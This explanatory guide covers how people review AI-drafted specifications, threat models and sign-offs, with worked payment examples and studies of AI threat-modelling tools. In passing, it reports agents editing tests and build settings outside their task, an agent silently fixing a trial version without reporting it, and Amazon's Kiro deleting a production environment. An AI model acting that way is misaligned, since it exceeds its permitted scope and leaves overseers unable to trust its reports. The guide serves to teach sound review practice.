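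She then reads the purpose, the failure rule, the assumption and the acceptance test before the rules for retrying. If she began with the solution, she might judge the requirements by whether it meets them rather than by whether they are right. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) takes its criteria for a good requirement partly from an international standard, under which requirements should be complete, consistent, unambiguous and verifiable, among other things. The acceptance test is verifiable, but it counts only orders, not charges, so it would pass even if a customer paid twice for one order.

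### Trace each claim to its source

The assumption is a claim about another company's system, so the engineer opens that company's guide. According to the guide, the company treats two requests as the same charge only if they have the same reference number, and it answers the second with the result of the first. The agent left out the condition that the numbers must match. Its draft gives every attempt a new number, so the company would treat a retry as a new charge and take the money again.

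This step finds the error. Neither sentence looks wrong alone, and numbering each attempt separately even sounds like good practice.

Reviewers also need to trace claims about a team's own code. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) examined files where teams describe their software's architecture to agents, and found 51 rules that the code already violated when they were written. At the ticket service, a specification might describe how the checkout is supposed to work instead of how it actually works.

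A source can also be wrong or incomplete. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes an agent that built a scientific model from a published paper. The source paper had left a term out of an equation, and the agent copied the omission. Only human review and extensive testing revealed it. Comparing the code with the source paper would not have exposed the error, because both lacked the term.

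If a 12-page design contains 40 claims and each takes three minutes to trace, the reader needs two hours. She can start with the claims about money, outside companies and existing data, and ask the author to supply a source for each of the others.

### Look for what is missing

*SpecBench* (Hamblin, Jayarajan and colleagues, 2026) sorts defects in specifications into omissions, ambiguities, inconsistencies and incorrect statements. To find omissions, the engineer can take every step that depends on a response from someone else and ask what happens if the response comes late, twice or never.

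The payment draft has no rule for an unknown result. If all the attempts go unanswered, the checkout tells the customer that they have not paid, although the company may have taken their money. The draft also has no rule for an answer that arrives after the checkout has released the seats. Agents often fill such gaps without asking. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) found that many failures in generated code came from plausible choices the model made about details the request had left open, which the user had never confirmed.

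AI reviewers can help with this search but can't be relied on to complete it. Hamblin and colleagues gave agents the original design proposals from five open-source projects, along with the code and earlier discussions, and asked them to find the problems that expert reviewers had raised at the time. The best agent, which used GPT-5.4, scored 44.4%, with widely agreed problems counting double. Newer models may do better. Agents got no credit for valid problems that the experts had missed, and AI systems judged which findings matched the experts'. The benchmark had no human score for comparison, so the result doesn't show that people would find more.

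### Test the alternatives and question the author

A rejected alternative is worth reading only if the reason for rejecting it could be false. The draft rejects asking the payment company about the first attempt because this would slow the checkout. If the request takes half a second, it adds 5% to a 10-second wait, which is a weak reason to risk a wrong charge. The engineer should also ask what would make the alternative the better choice. Here, asking the payment company would resolve the case where the result of the first attempt is unknown, which the draft has no rule for.

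None of the practitioners whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed described a tool that presents alternatives or records the rejected ones. If a design document lists a rejected alternative, an agent may have added it after the design was chosen, to complete the document.

Next, the engineer asks the author to explain one choice, preferably in conversation, where the author can't pass the question to an agent. She might ask why each attempt needs its own reference number. If the author says it helps with the log, she can ask what the payment company does with the number. An author who doesn't know hasn't checked the assumption the design depends on. One good answer doesn't show that the author understands the rest of the design, so the engineer should ask about a detail that would cause serious problems if it were wrong.

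### Try concrete cases

Finally, the engineer follows a $120 order through the specification. Sending the charge again "up to three times" means up to four attempts in total. The table shows the result under the draft and under the obvious correction, which is to use the same reference number for every attempt.

| What happens | Draft | Same number each time |
|---|---|---|
| The first request gets lost, and the retry succeeds | $120, one order | $120, one order |
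| The company takes the money, but its answer gets lost, and the retry succeeds | $240, one order | $120, one order |
| The company takes the money for every request it treats as new, but all its answers get lost | $480, no tickets | $120, no tickets |

A reader who had trusted the assumption could still find the double charge here, but probably only by writing down actual reference numbers, such as 5001 for the first attempt and 5002 for the second. The last row also shows that the correction isn't enough, because the checkout needs to find out from the company what happened before it releases the seats, and to keep the order pending if it still gets no answer.

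The acceptance test should then count charges as well as orders, and include the case where the company takes the money but its answer is lost. The draft's test would pass in the second row despite the $240.

Agents can also try cases. *E2E-SWE* (2026) describes having agents build software from a specification, then checking whether the code or the test caused each failure. This can reveal defects that are hard to find by reading. For example, an agent could build a trial version of the payment retry and run it against a simulated payment company that loses some answers. However, a capable agent might correct the reference numbers in the trial version without reporting it, leaving the error in the document.

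The engineer may not need to read the trial code. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* judged that a plain-language description of what the code does would expose 156 of 191 bugs in one model's code and 169 of 203 in another's, or a little over 80% of each. A reader could recognise these bugs if the description were accurate, but busy reviewers may notice fewer.

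### What a machine-checked proof saves

Concrete cases cover only the situations someone thinks of. A formal specification states requirements in mathematical language, so that a proof can cover every case in a model of the system. For every order *o*, the ticket service might require:

charges(*o*) ≤ 1

if confirmed(*o*), then charges(*o*) = 1

A person or an agent then writes a proof that the design meets these conditions, and a program called a proof checker verifies every step. If the checker accepts the proof, nobody has to read it, even if it is thousands of lines long and an unreliable agent wrote it. The reviewer still has to trust the checker and read the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. If the model includes lost answers and the company's real rule for reference numbers, the draft has no valid proof, because an order can be charged twice.

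But a person still has to judge whether the statement is the one the team wants, because the proof checker can't detect a missing condition. A checkout that never charges anyone or confirms an order meets both conditions. So does one that takes $120, loses the answer and releases the seats. To rule out the second outcome, the specification needs a third condition, that every charged order eventually ends in a confirmation or a refund.

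Assumptions need the same care. If the model includes the draft's claim that the company always recognises a repeated charge, the checker may accept a valid proof that nobody pays twice. If that claim is false, real customers could still pay twice. The code can also differ from the model, unless the proof covers the code.

*Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) describes this division of work in a mathematical project that used the proof assistant Isabelle. An agent drafted a document detailed enough to turn into machine-checked mathematics. The draft had missing or slightly wrong definitions, wrong assumptions and a few logical errors. Many of these mistakes passed the agent's simulated peer reviews, and only a human expert found them. The draft still saved time. It cost $70 and took two hours of computing and one day of human review, compared with about five days for a document that people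 wrote. It also helped the expert, who had not realised that one property needed stating.

That is one project in mathematics, where people can define the goal precisely. At the ticket service, a proof could show that no order is charged twice, but the owners would still have to decide who should pay the booking fee on a returned ticket.

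## Reviewing threat models drafted by agents

Many teams build a threat model by answering four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job. Amazon Web Services credits these questions to the security expert Adam Shostack.

Yun (2026), in *Threat Modeling Intensive with Complete AI*, describes how students on a training course answer the first question by drawing data flow diagrams, which show how information moves between the parts of a system. Suppose the ticket service takes card details on its own page. An agent might draw this diagram:

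```
                     |                     |
Customer's browser --|--> Checkout <-------|--> Payment company
                     |       |             |
                     |       v             |
                     |  Order database     |
                     |       ^             |
                     |       |             |
Box-office clerk ----|--> Refund tool -----|--> Payment company
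                     |                     |
```

The vertical lines are boundaries, where the service's software exchanges data with people or outside companies.

For the second question, many teams use STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created it in 1999, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them*.

| Category | Meaning | Example at the ticket service |
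|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A fraudster sends the checkout a "payment received" message in the payment company's name |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | A customer lowers the ticket price in the browser before ordering |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | A clerk refunds a friend, and the log shows only a login that all clerks share |
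| Information disclosure | Exposing data to the wrong people | A hostile script copies card details (skimming) |
| Denial of service | Making the system unusable | A bot reserves every seat for opening night and never pays |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one shouldn't have | A clerk who may only look up orders finds a way to issue refunds |

One attack can fall into several categories. A skimmer tampers with the page, obtains the card details, and can then pose as the customer.

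### Too many threats on the page, and some missing from it

Agents can now draft the whole threat model. In June 2026, AWS (2026) announced a preview of an agent that reads design documents or source code and proposes threats and defences in all six categories. The reviewer then has to dismiss the threats that don't matter and identify any that the agent missed.

The diagram above has six parts and six arrows, so applying every STRIDE category to each gives 72 combinations. Most produce a sentence that is true of almost any website, such as "an attacker could flood the checkout with traffic". To dismiss that threat, the engineer has to find out what limits traffic now, which takes longer than writing the sentence did. *THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon that produces about 12 threats per application, split into 240 attack steps. At two minutes a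 step, checking them all would take 8 hours, which is the engineer's entire reviewing time for a week.

A draft that omits skimming may still contain only true statements and list only defences that work. A reviewer who has spent the morning dismissing generic threats may also have little attention left for thinking of new ones. Vendors now advertise help with finding omitted threats. Ben Oster of ThreatModeler, quoted in Help Net Security's *ThreatModeler introduces Nexus to automate threat modeling with AI governance* (2026), says that finding flaws in code has become cheap and that the hard part includes "catching what is missing".

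### Early tests with known threats

Some early tests asked language models only to assign STRIDE categories to threats that people had already found. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025) tested five models on six threats to 5G mobile networks, using four prompting methods, and described two typical errors.

The researchers call one type of error an "incorrect threat perspective". In one threat, an attacker impersonates the part of the network that manages phones' access. Every model classified this as spoofing, but the expected answer was information disclosure, because the phone user's personal data is leaked. This error is debatable, since the prompt gave only the threat's name, which contained the word "impersonation", and the researchers concede that their classification may not be the only valid one.

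The models' other error was missing second-order threats, which follow from a first attack. For eavesdropping on a link inside the network, the models nearly always chose only information disclosure, although the telecoms standards also list spoofing and tampering as possible results. An agent at the ticket service could make the same mistake by listing a clerk's stolen password as a leak without mentioning the refunds the thief could issue with it.

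A follow-up, *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026), tested 52 configurations of eight relatively small open models. Extra training on security or telecoms texts didn't consistently help. Larger models generally did better, but the researchers judged the gains "neither consistent nor sufficient" for reliable threat modelling. Results from small models reveal little about the best current ones. The task also leaves out the hardest part of threat modelling, finding the threat.

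### Applications with known vulnerabilities

*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) compares how well two tools find threats. The Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool derives threats from a diagram using STRIDE, while ThreMoLIA, the researchers' own tool, used OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers tested both on two applications that programmers had deliberately made insecure for practice: AzureGoat, with 7 known vulnerabilities, and VulnBank, a banking application with 63.

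Both tools received diagrams and descriptions of the applications but not the lists of vulnerabilities. An expert then counted a vulnerability as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

| Application | Tool and input | Vulnerabilities covered |
|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | Microsoft's tool | 4 of 7 |
| AzureGoat | ThreMoLIA | 7 of 7 |
| VulnBank | Microsoft's tool | 35 of 63 |
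| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, diagram only | 46 of 63 |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, with some project documents | 54 of 63 |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, with more documents | 52 of 63 |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, last two results merged | 58 of 63 |

With its best results, ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 vulnerabilities (93%), and Microsoft's tool covered 39 (56%). Part of the gap comes from the ten vulnerabilities in VulnBank's AI customer support. ThreMoLIA, which also draws on catalogues of attacks on AI systems, found all ten, while Microsoft's tool found none. Of VulnBank's other 53 vulnerabilities, ThreMoLIA found 48 and Microsoft's tool found 35.

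The score doesn't penalise false or irrelevant threats, so a tool that listed every attack ever recorded would get 100%. Adamov and colleagues reason, fairly, that a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching vulnerability, but a reviewer still has to read it. They combined three runs of ThreMoLIA for each setting and ran Microsoft's tool once, which may have helped ThreMoLIA. They renamed the applications in case GPT-5's training data included them, although a new name may not hide a familiar design.

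Still, this is better evidence than a comparison with one expert's list, because the vulnerabilities are known to exist. Even though the researchers supplied the diagram, no single setting covered more than 54 of VulnBank's 63 vulnerabilities, which gives some idea of how much an agent can miss.

### Expert checks and AI raters

ThreatForest, described by Leo and colleagues, works from an application's code and can pause at three points for an expert. At the first, the expert confirms or corrects what the system has inferred, such as which services the application uses and how sensitive its data are. At the second, an agent asks follow-up questions, starting with whether the application is already in use. At the third, the expert sees each threat and judges whether it makes sense, whether its priority is right, whether it is a false positive and whether any threats are missing. The system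 applies simple edits directly and sends written comments back to the agent that drafted the threats.

This is a sensible division of work, because the expert can correct a misunderstanding before the system builds hundreds of attack steps on it. But the question about missing threats comes last, when the agent's list may already have anchored the expert's thinking.

Leo and colleagues tested the system on seven sample applications, mainly by having a panel of AI raters score the results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the threats, attack steps and defences scored 0.63 to 0.68, but the system scored only 0.29 for matching each attack step to a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. When the same model did the whole job in a single request, the matching score rose to 0.63, so the fault was mostly in the matching component. The single request also scored as well as or better than the full system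 on the quality of individual items, but it covered less.

The raters agreed closely, but they could share the same errors, as AI systems often do. Leo and colleagues acknowledge that AI judges tend to be lenient and to favour their own output. They added a second check that could only lower scores, and found their panel stricter than a single AI judge. Experts might still disagree with both the panel and the single judge. A score of 0.65 also doesn't mean that 65% of the real threats were found. Measuring that share would require a list of known vulnerabilities like the one for VulnBank.

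### Threat modelling for many teams

The volume of threat modelling work was a problem before coding agents. SAFECode's *Threat Modeling at Scale* (2023) listed frequent releases, scattered developers and large numbers of teams among the things that make threat modelling slow and complex. Agents add to this work by producing more designs and code to assess.

In one of the larger examples, the travel company TUI uses Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, to scale threat modelling for more than 100 teams, according to a team from Amazon and TUI. Shostack (2026), in *Appsec roundup*, found many of the design decisions interesting but noted that much of the team's account concerns implementation details. The number of teams shows that a company can organise AI-assisted threat modelling widely, but it doesn't measure how many threats the models miss.

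Other companies give similar reasons for using AI. Adobe's *Scaling your threat modeling program using GenAI* predicts "significant bottlenecks" if the company relied on manual threat models alone. Twilio's *Beyond the checklist* cites the number of teams designing at once and describes an in-house assistant that lets them address threats as they start a design. Box's *Big Cybersecurity Bet #4* says that design reviews grow only as fast as the security staff, and that coding agents now need security guidance too, so documents written only for people slow the agents down. DigitalOcean's *Product Security in the Post-AI Era* says the speed of AI has broken the whole software development process. Anderson (2026), writing for the insurer GEICO in *The Agentic SDLC*, argues that no process based on approval gates can keep up with the volume agents produce. These arguments come from people who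 run security programmes, and they explain why companies automate the work but give less evidence of how well the automation performs.

Companies differ in which parts of the job they leave to people. AWS requires its own teams to submit a threat model before a security review can begin, and a "Security Guardian" helps each team. Anthropic combines automatic checks with reviews by agents, sets hard limits on what each system can access, and relies on people where it expects their judgement to matter most.

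The figures in such accounts mostly measure effort or convenience. ThreatModeler claims that an unnamed financial firm halved its threat modelling effort, but a team could also do that by overlooking more threats. Dropzone AI's *scaling threat modeling with ai copilots*, a vendor's account of one team's assistant, reports that developers could use the assistant's drafts as a starting point and correct them quickly, but security engineers wanted accuracy closer to 70% before relying on it.

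### Check the system diagram

A reviewer should start with the diagram, because an agent can't reliably find threats to a part of the system it doesn't know about. Dropzone AI reported that incomplete diagrams led to equally incomplete reasoning. TechTarget's *How to operationalize threat modeling with AI* warns that poor documentation tends to leave gaps in data flows, outside dependencies and boundaries.

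The ticket service's diagram has such a gap. Suppose the marketing department has added another company's visitor-counting script to the payment page. The script runs in the customer's browser, next to the form for card details, and sends data to the company that made it. The diagram shows neither the script nor that company, so an agent working from it could easily overlook skimming.

The engineer can find the script by opening the payment page and listing every outside address the browser contacts. She can do the same for the servers, then follow one purchase and one refund through the diagram. If something is missing, the agent should redraw the diagram and redraft the threats before she reads further.

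### Ask what enforces each boundary

Many guides call the lines on the diagram trust boundaries. Shostack (2026), in *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)*, now prefers "boundary" because some of his students got stuck on the meaning of "trust". He explains that people use "boundary" for a place, the policy that applies there and the technical system that enforces the policy. A reviewer can list each boundary in a table with columns for the place, policy and enforcing system, then look for rows with no enforcing system.

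| Place | Policy | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Browser to checkout | The service sets the price | The checkout ignores the browser's price and looks it up |
| Payment company to checkout | Only the payment company can report a payment | A digital signature on every message |
| Clerk to refund tool | Only supervisors can refund more than $200 | Nothing. The tool hides the button from clerks but accepts their requests |
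| Outside script to payment page | The script can count visitors but not read card details | Nothing |

An agent that reads the policy in a design document may report the refund limit as a working defence when it isn't one. The engineer can discover this by sending a refund request over the limit, such as $300, from a clerk's test account.

Shostack gives the example of the Codecov incident, in which a script for uploading test data could read a software pipeline's secrets and connect to any outside machine. The visitor-counting script has similar access to card details.

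### Look for omissions

The engineer writes her own list of threats without looking at the agent's. If the agent worked through STRIDE, she can use a different method: start from what an attacker might want, such as card numbers or free seats, and work backwards through the ways to get it. An attack tree records this reasoning, with the attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it below.

The errors in the 5G study suggest also asking, for each threat, what the attacker could do next and who else would suffer. A bot that holds every seat harms the theatre, and if it resells the seats at a higher price, it also harms customers.

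Comparing the two lists gives an estimate of how many threats both missed, by the same reasoning as for two readers of any document. Suppose that, after removing duplicates and invalid entries, the engineer has 12 threats, the agent has 15, and 9 are on both lists. She found 60% of the agent's threats, so her 12 are probably about 60% of the total:

estimated total = (threats on list 1 × threats on list 2) / threats on both = 12 × 15 / 9 = 20

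Together they list 12 + 15 − 9 = 18 threats, so about 2 are missing. This is a rough figure. With 8 matches, the estimated total would be 22.5, with 3.5 missing, and with 10 it would be 18, with 1 missing.

How the lists are prepared also affects the estimate. If three of the agent's 15 threats were invalid, and none of them was on the engineer's list, the estimate would fall from 20 to 16. Someone also has to decide whether "hostile script on the payment page" and "theft of card details" are the same threat. Treating them as different lowers the number of matches and raises the estimate.

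### Why similar reviewers make the estimate too low

The calculation assumes that a threat on the first list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This assumption fails when the reviewers are similar, because they find the same threats easy to spot. Suppose there are 35 threats. Ten are obvious, and both reviewers find them all. The other 25 are obscure, and each reviewer independently finds a fifth of them. Each reviewer lists 15 threats, and the two lists share the 10 obvious ones and, on average, 1 obscure one.

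The estimate is 15 × 15 / 11, or about 20 threats. The reviewers know of 19, so they would conclude that they had missed one or two, when they had missed 16.

The size of the error depends on how strongly their findings go together. Let N be the real number of threats, a and b the shares that the two reviewers find, and c the covariance between their findings, which is zero if they find threats independently. They share about N(ab + c) threats, so the estimate comes to roughly

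N × ab / (ab + c)

If c is positive, the estimate is too low. If one reviewer looked only at payments and the other only at refunds, c would be negative and the estimate too high.

In the VulnBank results, two settings of the same tool, ThreMoLIA, covered 54 and 52 vulnerabilities, and merging their lists gave 58. If the merged list simply combined the two, they shared 48, and the estimated total is 54 × 52 / 48 = 58.5. A team that relied on this estimate would conclude that the merged list was missing almost nothing, but the application had 63 known vulnerabilities.

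Two runs of one agent are therefore a poor basis for this estimate. An agent and a person working separately are better, and pairing the agent with a box-office manager who has seen how customers cheat may be better still. Even then, the team should treat the result as a minimum, so an estimate of zero missing threats isn't a reason to stop looking.

### Judge severity for this system

An agent may rate a threat by how serious it usually is rather than how serious it is for the system under review. A flood of traffic that takes a site offline is expensive for most online shops. But the ticket service sells most of its tickets at the door, so an hour offline costs it little, whereas skimming could expose every customer who pays by card.

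It helps to require each threat to be a full sentence that names the attacker, the attacker's access, the action and its consequences. ThreatForest's threats include these four parts, and a program checks that each threat refers to a real part of the application. Written this way, "Data could be stolen" becomes "the company behind the visitor-counting script copies card numbers from the payment page and sells them". If nobody can complete the sentence for the ticket service, the threat is probably generic and can go to the bottom of the list.

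The engineer can also group threats that share a defence. If 30 attack steps all depend on a clerk's stolen password, she can judge them together by asking what a second login check would prevent. She should still look at a few threats the agent rated minor, because a wrong rating can hide a serious threat almost as well as leaving it out.

### Find each mitigation in the code

A threat model may list a defence that nobody has built. In Help Net Security's *Apiiro introduces AI Threat Modeling to identify risks before code exists* (2026), the security vendor Apiiro claims that standalone threat modelling tools can't confirm whether anyone implemented the defences they propose, and that these tools flag threats that existing defences already handle. Apiiro has a commercial interest in making both claims because it sells a product that compares the threat model with the code, but a reviewer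 can check for either problem without such a product.

For every serious threat, the author should point to the code or setting that stops it, and to a test that fails if someone removes the defence. Suppose the agent writes that the payment page runs only approved scripts, and links to the setting. The team might have switched the setting to a mode in which browsers report forbidden scripts but still run them, intending it for a trial, and never changed it back. An agent that finds the setting may still call the threat resolved. The engineer can add a harmless unapproved script to a test copy of the page and see whether it runs.

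Some threat models are written too early for this check. ThreatModeler cites a survey of 250 people in which threat modelling for AI-generated code happened before the code was written 31% of the time, during the writing 45%, and afterwards 24%. If the code doesn't exist yet, the team can add each defence to the specification as an acceptance test and mark the threat as open until the test passes.

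The fourth question, whether the team did a good enough job, comes up again whenever the system changes. According to Help Net Security's *ThreatModeler NexusAI tracks architectural changes and proposes security updates* (2026), ThreatModeler says its newest agent identifies changes to a system's architecture and proposes updates for a person to review. If marketing adds a second script to the payment page, the engineer should review the diagram again even if an agent proposes no new threats.

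## Signing off and answering for the result

After the reviewers finish, someone signs the document. At the ticket service this takes one click, which puts a name and a green tick beside the document. A colleague who sees the tick a year later may take it to mean "I read this", "the team followed its process" or "I answer for this", though the signer may have meant only one of these.

### What a signature can mean

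A reviewer can sign "I read this" for only half of a document. A compliance officer can honestly sign that the team followed its process without opening the threat model, as long as it exists and two engineers reviewed it. A director can sign "I answer for this" without reading anything, because it is a promise to take responsibility for what happens later. Companies often need that promise from a director because only someone at that level can pay for the repair.

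Even honest approvals can mislead when people mistake one meaning of approval for another. Suppose three people approve the threat model for the payment page. The security engineer read only the half about the refund tool, the compliance officer checked that every required section was present, and the head of product signed because two colleagues already had. The launch manager sees three approvals and assumes that three people read the whole document. If they had, and each had independently caught half of the serious errors, one error in eight would remain. But only the security engineer read any of it, and if she caught half of the errors in her half, she found a quarter of the total and three quarters remain.

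The wording of a sign-off doesn't always make clear what the signer is certifying. In the Linux kernel project, a person who adds a "Signed-off-by" tag certifies that they have the right to submit the code under its licence, but a newcomer could easily misread the tag as a claim about quality. Authors can also blur the difference between approval and review. One developer told Newman and colleagues that people in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review".

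People also disagree about who should answer for an automated change. Respondents to the LeadDev survey were more likely to hold the person who requested the change accountable than the person who approved it.

### The licensed engineer's "responsible charge"

The strictest form of sign-off comes from older branches of engineering. In the United States, a licensed engineer seals the plans for a bridge or a water system, and the seal means that the engineer personally knows the work and is responsible for it. Engineers may seal only work done under their "responsible charge". The model law of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which state licensing boards use as a template, defines responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision.

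Each state writes its own version of the rule. Slides from North Carolina's transport department (NCDOT, 2026) summarise that state's version. Under it, engineers must have full professional knowledge of the work and control over it. They must know its scope, limits and special requirements, and be able to answer questions about the decisions in it. They must also use their authority to change or reject the work, both while it is in progress and at the end.

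The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a professional body that doesn't issue licences, defines responsible charge in a way that explicitly excludes anyone who only reviews documents after others have prepared them and has no part in developing the design. Under this standard, a senior engineer who first sees a payment design when the agent has finished it could not seal it, however carefully she read it.

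### An engineer who checked one draft and skimmed another

NSPE's ethics board applied this standard to AI drafts in case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. An environmental engineer, "Engineer A", had to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to the infrastructure at the same site. The mentor who used to check the engineer's reports had retired. Engineer A used AI tools to draft the report and the designs.

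Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for phrases the AI might have copied. Engineer A gave the designs only a cursory review and made a few adjustments to suit the site. The client then found that some dimensions didn't line up and that safety features required by local regulations were missing.

The board decided that the report had remained under Engineer A's direction and control, and compared the checking to an engineer's review of an intern's draft. It still called the use of AI for the report partly unethical, because Engineer A had uploaded the client's information without permission and left out necessary citations. The board did not object to the tool itself for the designs, but found that Engineer A had committed a violation by sealing the documents without maintaining responsible charge over the tool and its output.

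The board also said that before sealing the designs, Engineer A should have set guidelines and constraints for the solution, questioned what the tool proposed, understood the result, and accepted it only once satisfied that it met both personal and professional standards. AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as work by a person.

The decision on the report is hard to reconcile with the ban on reviewing only after the fact, since an AI wrote the whole first draft. The board doesn't discuss this. Perhaps it mattered that Engineer A had observed the site for over a year, gathered the material and refined the prompts, and so was much more involved than a reviewer who first sees a document in a queue.

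The case is a ruling on professional ethics, so it provides no evidence that engineers who seal documents catch more errors than other reviewers, and here the client caught the errors.

### What most software approvals leave out

Ordinary software approval usually carries no such duty. A developer who approves a bad payment design may lose a colleague's respect or even a job, but few American software engineers have an engineering licence to lose. The national council stopped offering its software exam in 2019 because so few people took it. Many approvers also had no part in the work before it reached them.

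NSPE's *Position Statement No. 03-1774—Artificial Intelligence* (2023) would narrow this gap for some systems. NSPE wants people who design, develop or oversee AI that directly affects public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. It also advised NIST, the US standards agency, that a licensed engineer or certified person should have the authority to approve or reject an AI project.

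Software teams could not apply responsible charge to every design. An engineer who had to take part in ten designs a week from the start would have no time to read them. But she could do it for the few that matter most. Before the agent starts on the payment design, she could tell it that the service must never store card numbers and that refunds can't run while finance is closing its books. She would then review the design against constraints she had set, and would know which to check first.

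### What Amazon reportedly required

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president at Amazon, had told staff that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Amazon's retail website had suffered four severe incidents in a week, one of which locked shoppers out of the checkout for about six hours. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) and Futurism both repeated the sign-off requirement as fact. Copies of the newspaper's text differ on whether the rule was new. The version Orosz quotes has "require", while the one reposted on SoylentNews has "will now require".

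Amazon replied that reports of new approval requirements were false. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Proceed with caution*, the company denied requiring senior sign-off on junior and mid-level engineers' AI-assisted changes. Amazon also said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In the one AI-related incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon blamed its own systems for letting the mistake spread widely.

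Other reports suggest that managers at least wanted more caution. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites CNBC's account of a note in which Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. She also cites the Financial Times's claim that someone deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes from a document before the meeting about the outages. These reports don't settle whether the approval rule ever existed.

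According to the Financial Times, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and recreated the environment for a customer cost calculator in the company's cloud business in December 2025, which interrupted the service for 13 hours. Amazon attributes the incident to misconfigured access controls and says its new safeguards include "mandatory peer review for production access".

### More scrutiny, or only another name

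Suppose a company adopted the reported rule, and a senior engineer had to review the work of six junior colleagues who each make ten AI-assisted changes a week. If she spends 10 minutes on each change, she needs 10 hours a week. If her manager gives her two hours, she has 2 minutes per change, which is enough time to read the description and approve the change.

The rule might still affect how carefully junior engineers check their work. They may check it more carefully if they have to show it to a senior colleague or, as apenwarr argues, less carefully because they expect her to find the mistakes. To find out what the rule adds, the company could record how long each approval takes and how many changes come back with a substantive objection, and plant defects to see whether the approvers catch them. If most approvals take under a minute and almost no changes come back with an objection,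 the rule has probably added only an approver's name to each change.

The rule also has to apply to the right work. In the one incident that Amazon links to an AI tool, the engineer acted on bad advice. A rule about AI-assisted changes would have helped only if the engineer had mentioned the advice and the senior colleague had asked where it came from. By contrast, a check on access to live systems lets a colleague limit in advance what an agent can delete. That requires one decision about permissions, which a person can consider properly, instead of dozens about individual changes.

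### The rules at OWASP and Debian

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, recommends in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that every AI-generated change have a human owner responsible for its correctness, security and maintenance. A developer must approve the change before it merges, and approval means that the developer has reviewed and understood it. An AI reviewer's approval is not a substitute. The team should also record who approved each change and which tool and model version produced it.

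The same OWASP guidance warns that agents often edit files outside their assigned task, such as tests and build settings, and that reviewers who concentrate on the requested change miss these edits. It therefore tells reviewers to look at every file and not to approve a change from its description alone. The guidance is binding only if a company adopts it.

In August 2026, developers at Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, voted on eight proposals about AI-assisted contributions, including a ban. The winner, in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools. In head-to-head counts, it beat its closest rival by 203 votes to 148 and "none of the above" by 281 to 126. Contributors must understand, review and test AI output before they submit it, and they remain accountable for it. Debian encourages but doesn't require them to disclose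 their use of AI.

Debian's resolution requires the person who submits the work to review it, but doesn't require a second reader. Newman and colleagues therefore overstate Debian's position when they describe both organisations as requiring human review of every pull request. The resolution makes one person answerable, but if the submitter has misunderstood how refunds work, rereading the draft with the same misunderstanding won't help.

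### Responsibility that colleagues share

In ordinary peer review, the author and reviewers share responsibility. Authors take more care when they know a respected colleague will read their work, and a colleague who has discussed it feels partly responsible for the result. Alami, Jensen and Ernst studied this in *Accountability in code review* (2025), using interviews with 16 engineers followed by group sessions that compared review by colleagues with review assisted by a language model. According to Newman and colleagues' summary, the study found that AI review tools weaken the collective accountability of peer review, partly because there is little human interaction and no reciprocity. An engineer can't owe a language model an explanation, and the model has nothing at stake if the change fails.

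This small qualitative study looked at how responsible people felt, not at the number of defects. Even so, it suggests a drawback that detection rates don't measure. If an AI reviewer handles the whole discussion of a design and a senior engineer only adds her approval at the end, the tool shows the same two names as before, but she and the author may never have talked. A 10-minute conversation about the hardest decision would restore some of that contact. It should happen before she signs, while the author can still change the design.

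### Blame without control

A signature can also put blame on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure despite having had little control over the system, and this protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators there received much of the blame after they took a control-room light to mean that a valve had closed, when it showed only that the system had sent the valve the signal to close.

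Elish relies on a few well-known accidents, so her work explains how this happens but not how often. At the ticket service, for example, a manager might ask the senior engineer to approve 30 designs a week, and the engineer might approve one that leaves out the defence against skimming. If a theft followed, investigators would find the engineer's name in the approval log but not the manager's.

Orosz is stricter and holds engineers responsible if they let an agent run unchecked and it causes an outage, just as nobody blames the text editor when someone deletes the wrong lines. He also acknowledges that companies push engineers to use agents for as much work as possible. His argument is strongest for someone who chose the agent's permissions and could have restricted them, and much weaker for a reviewer who had 2 minutes and no power to reject the work.

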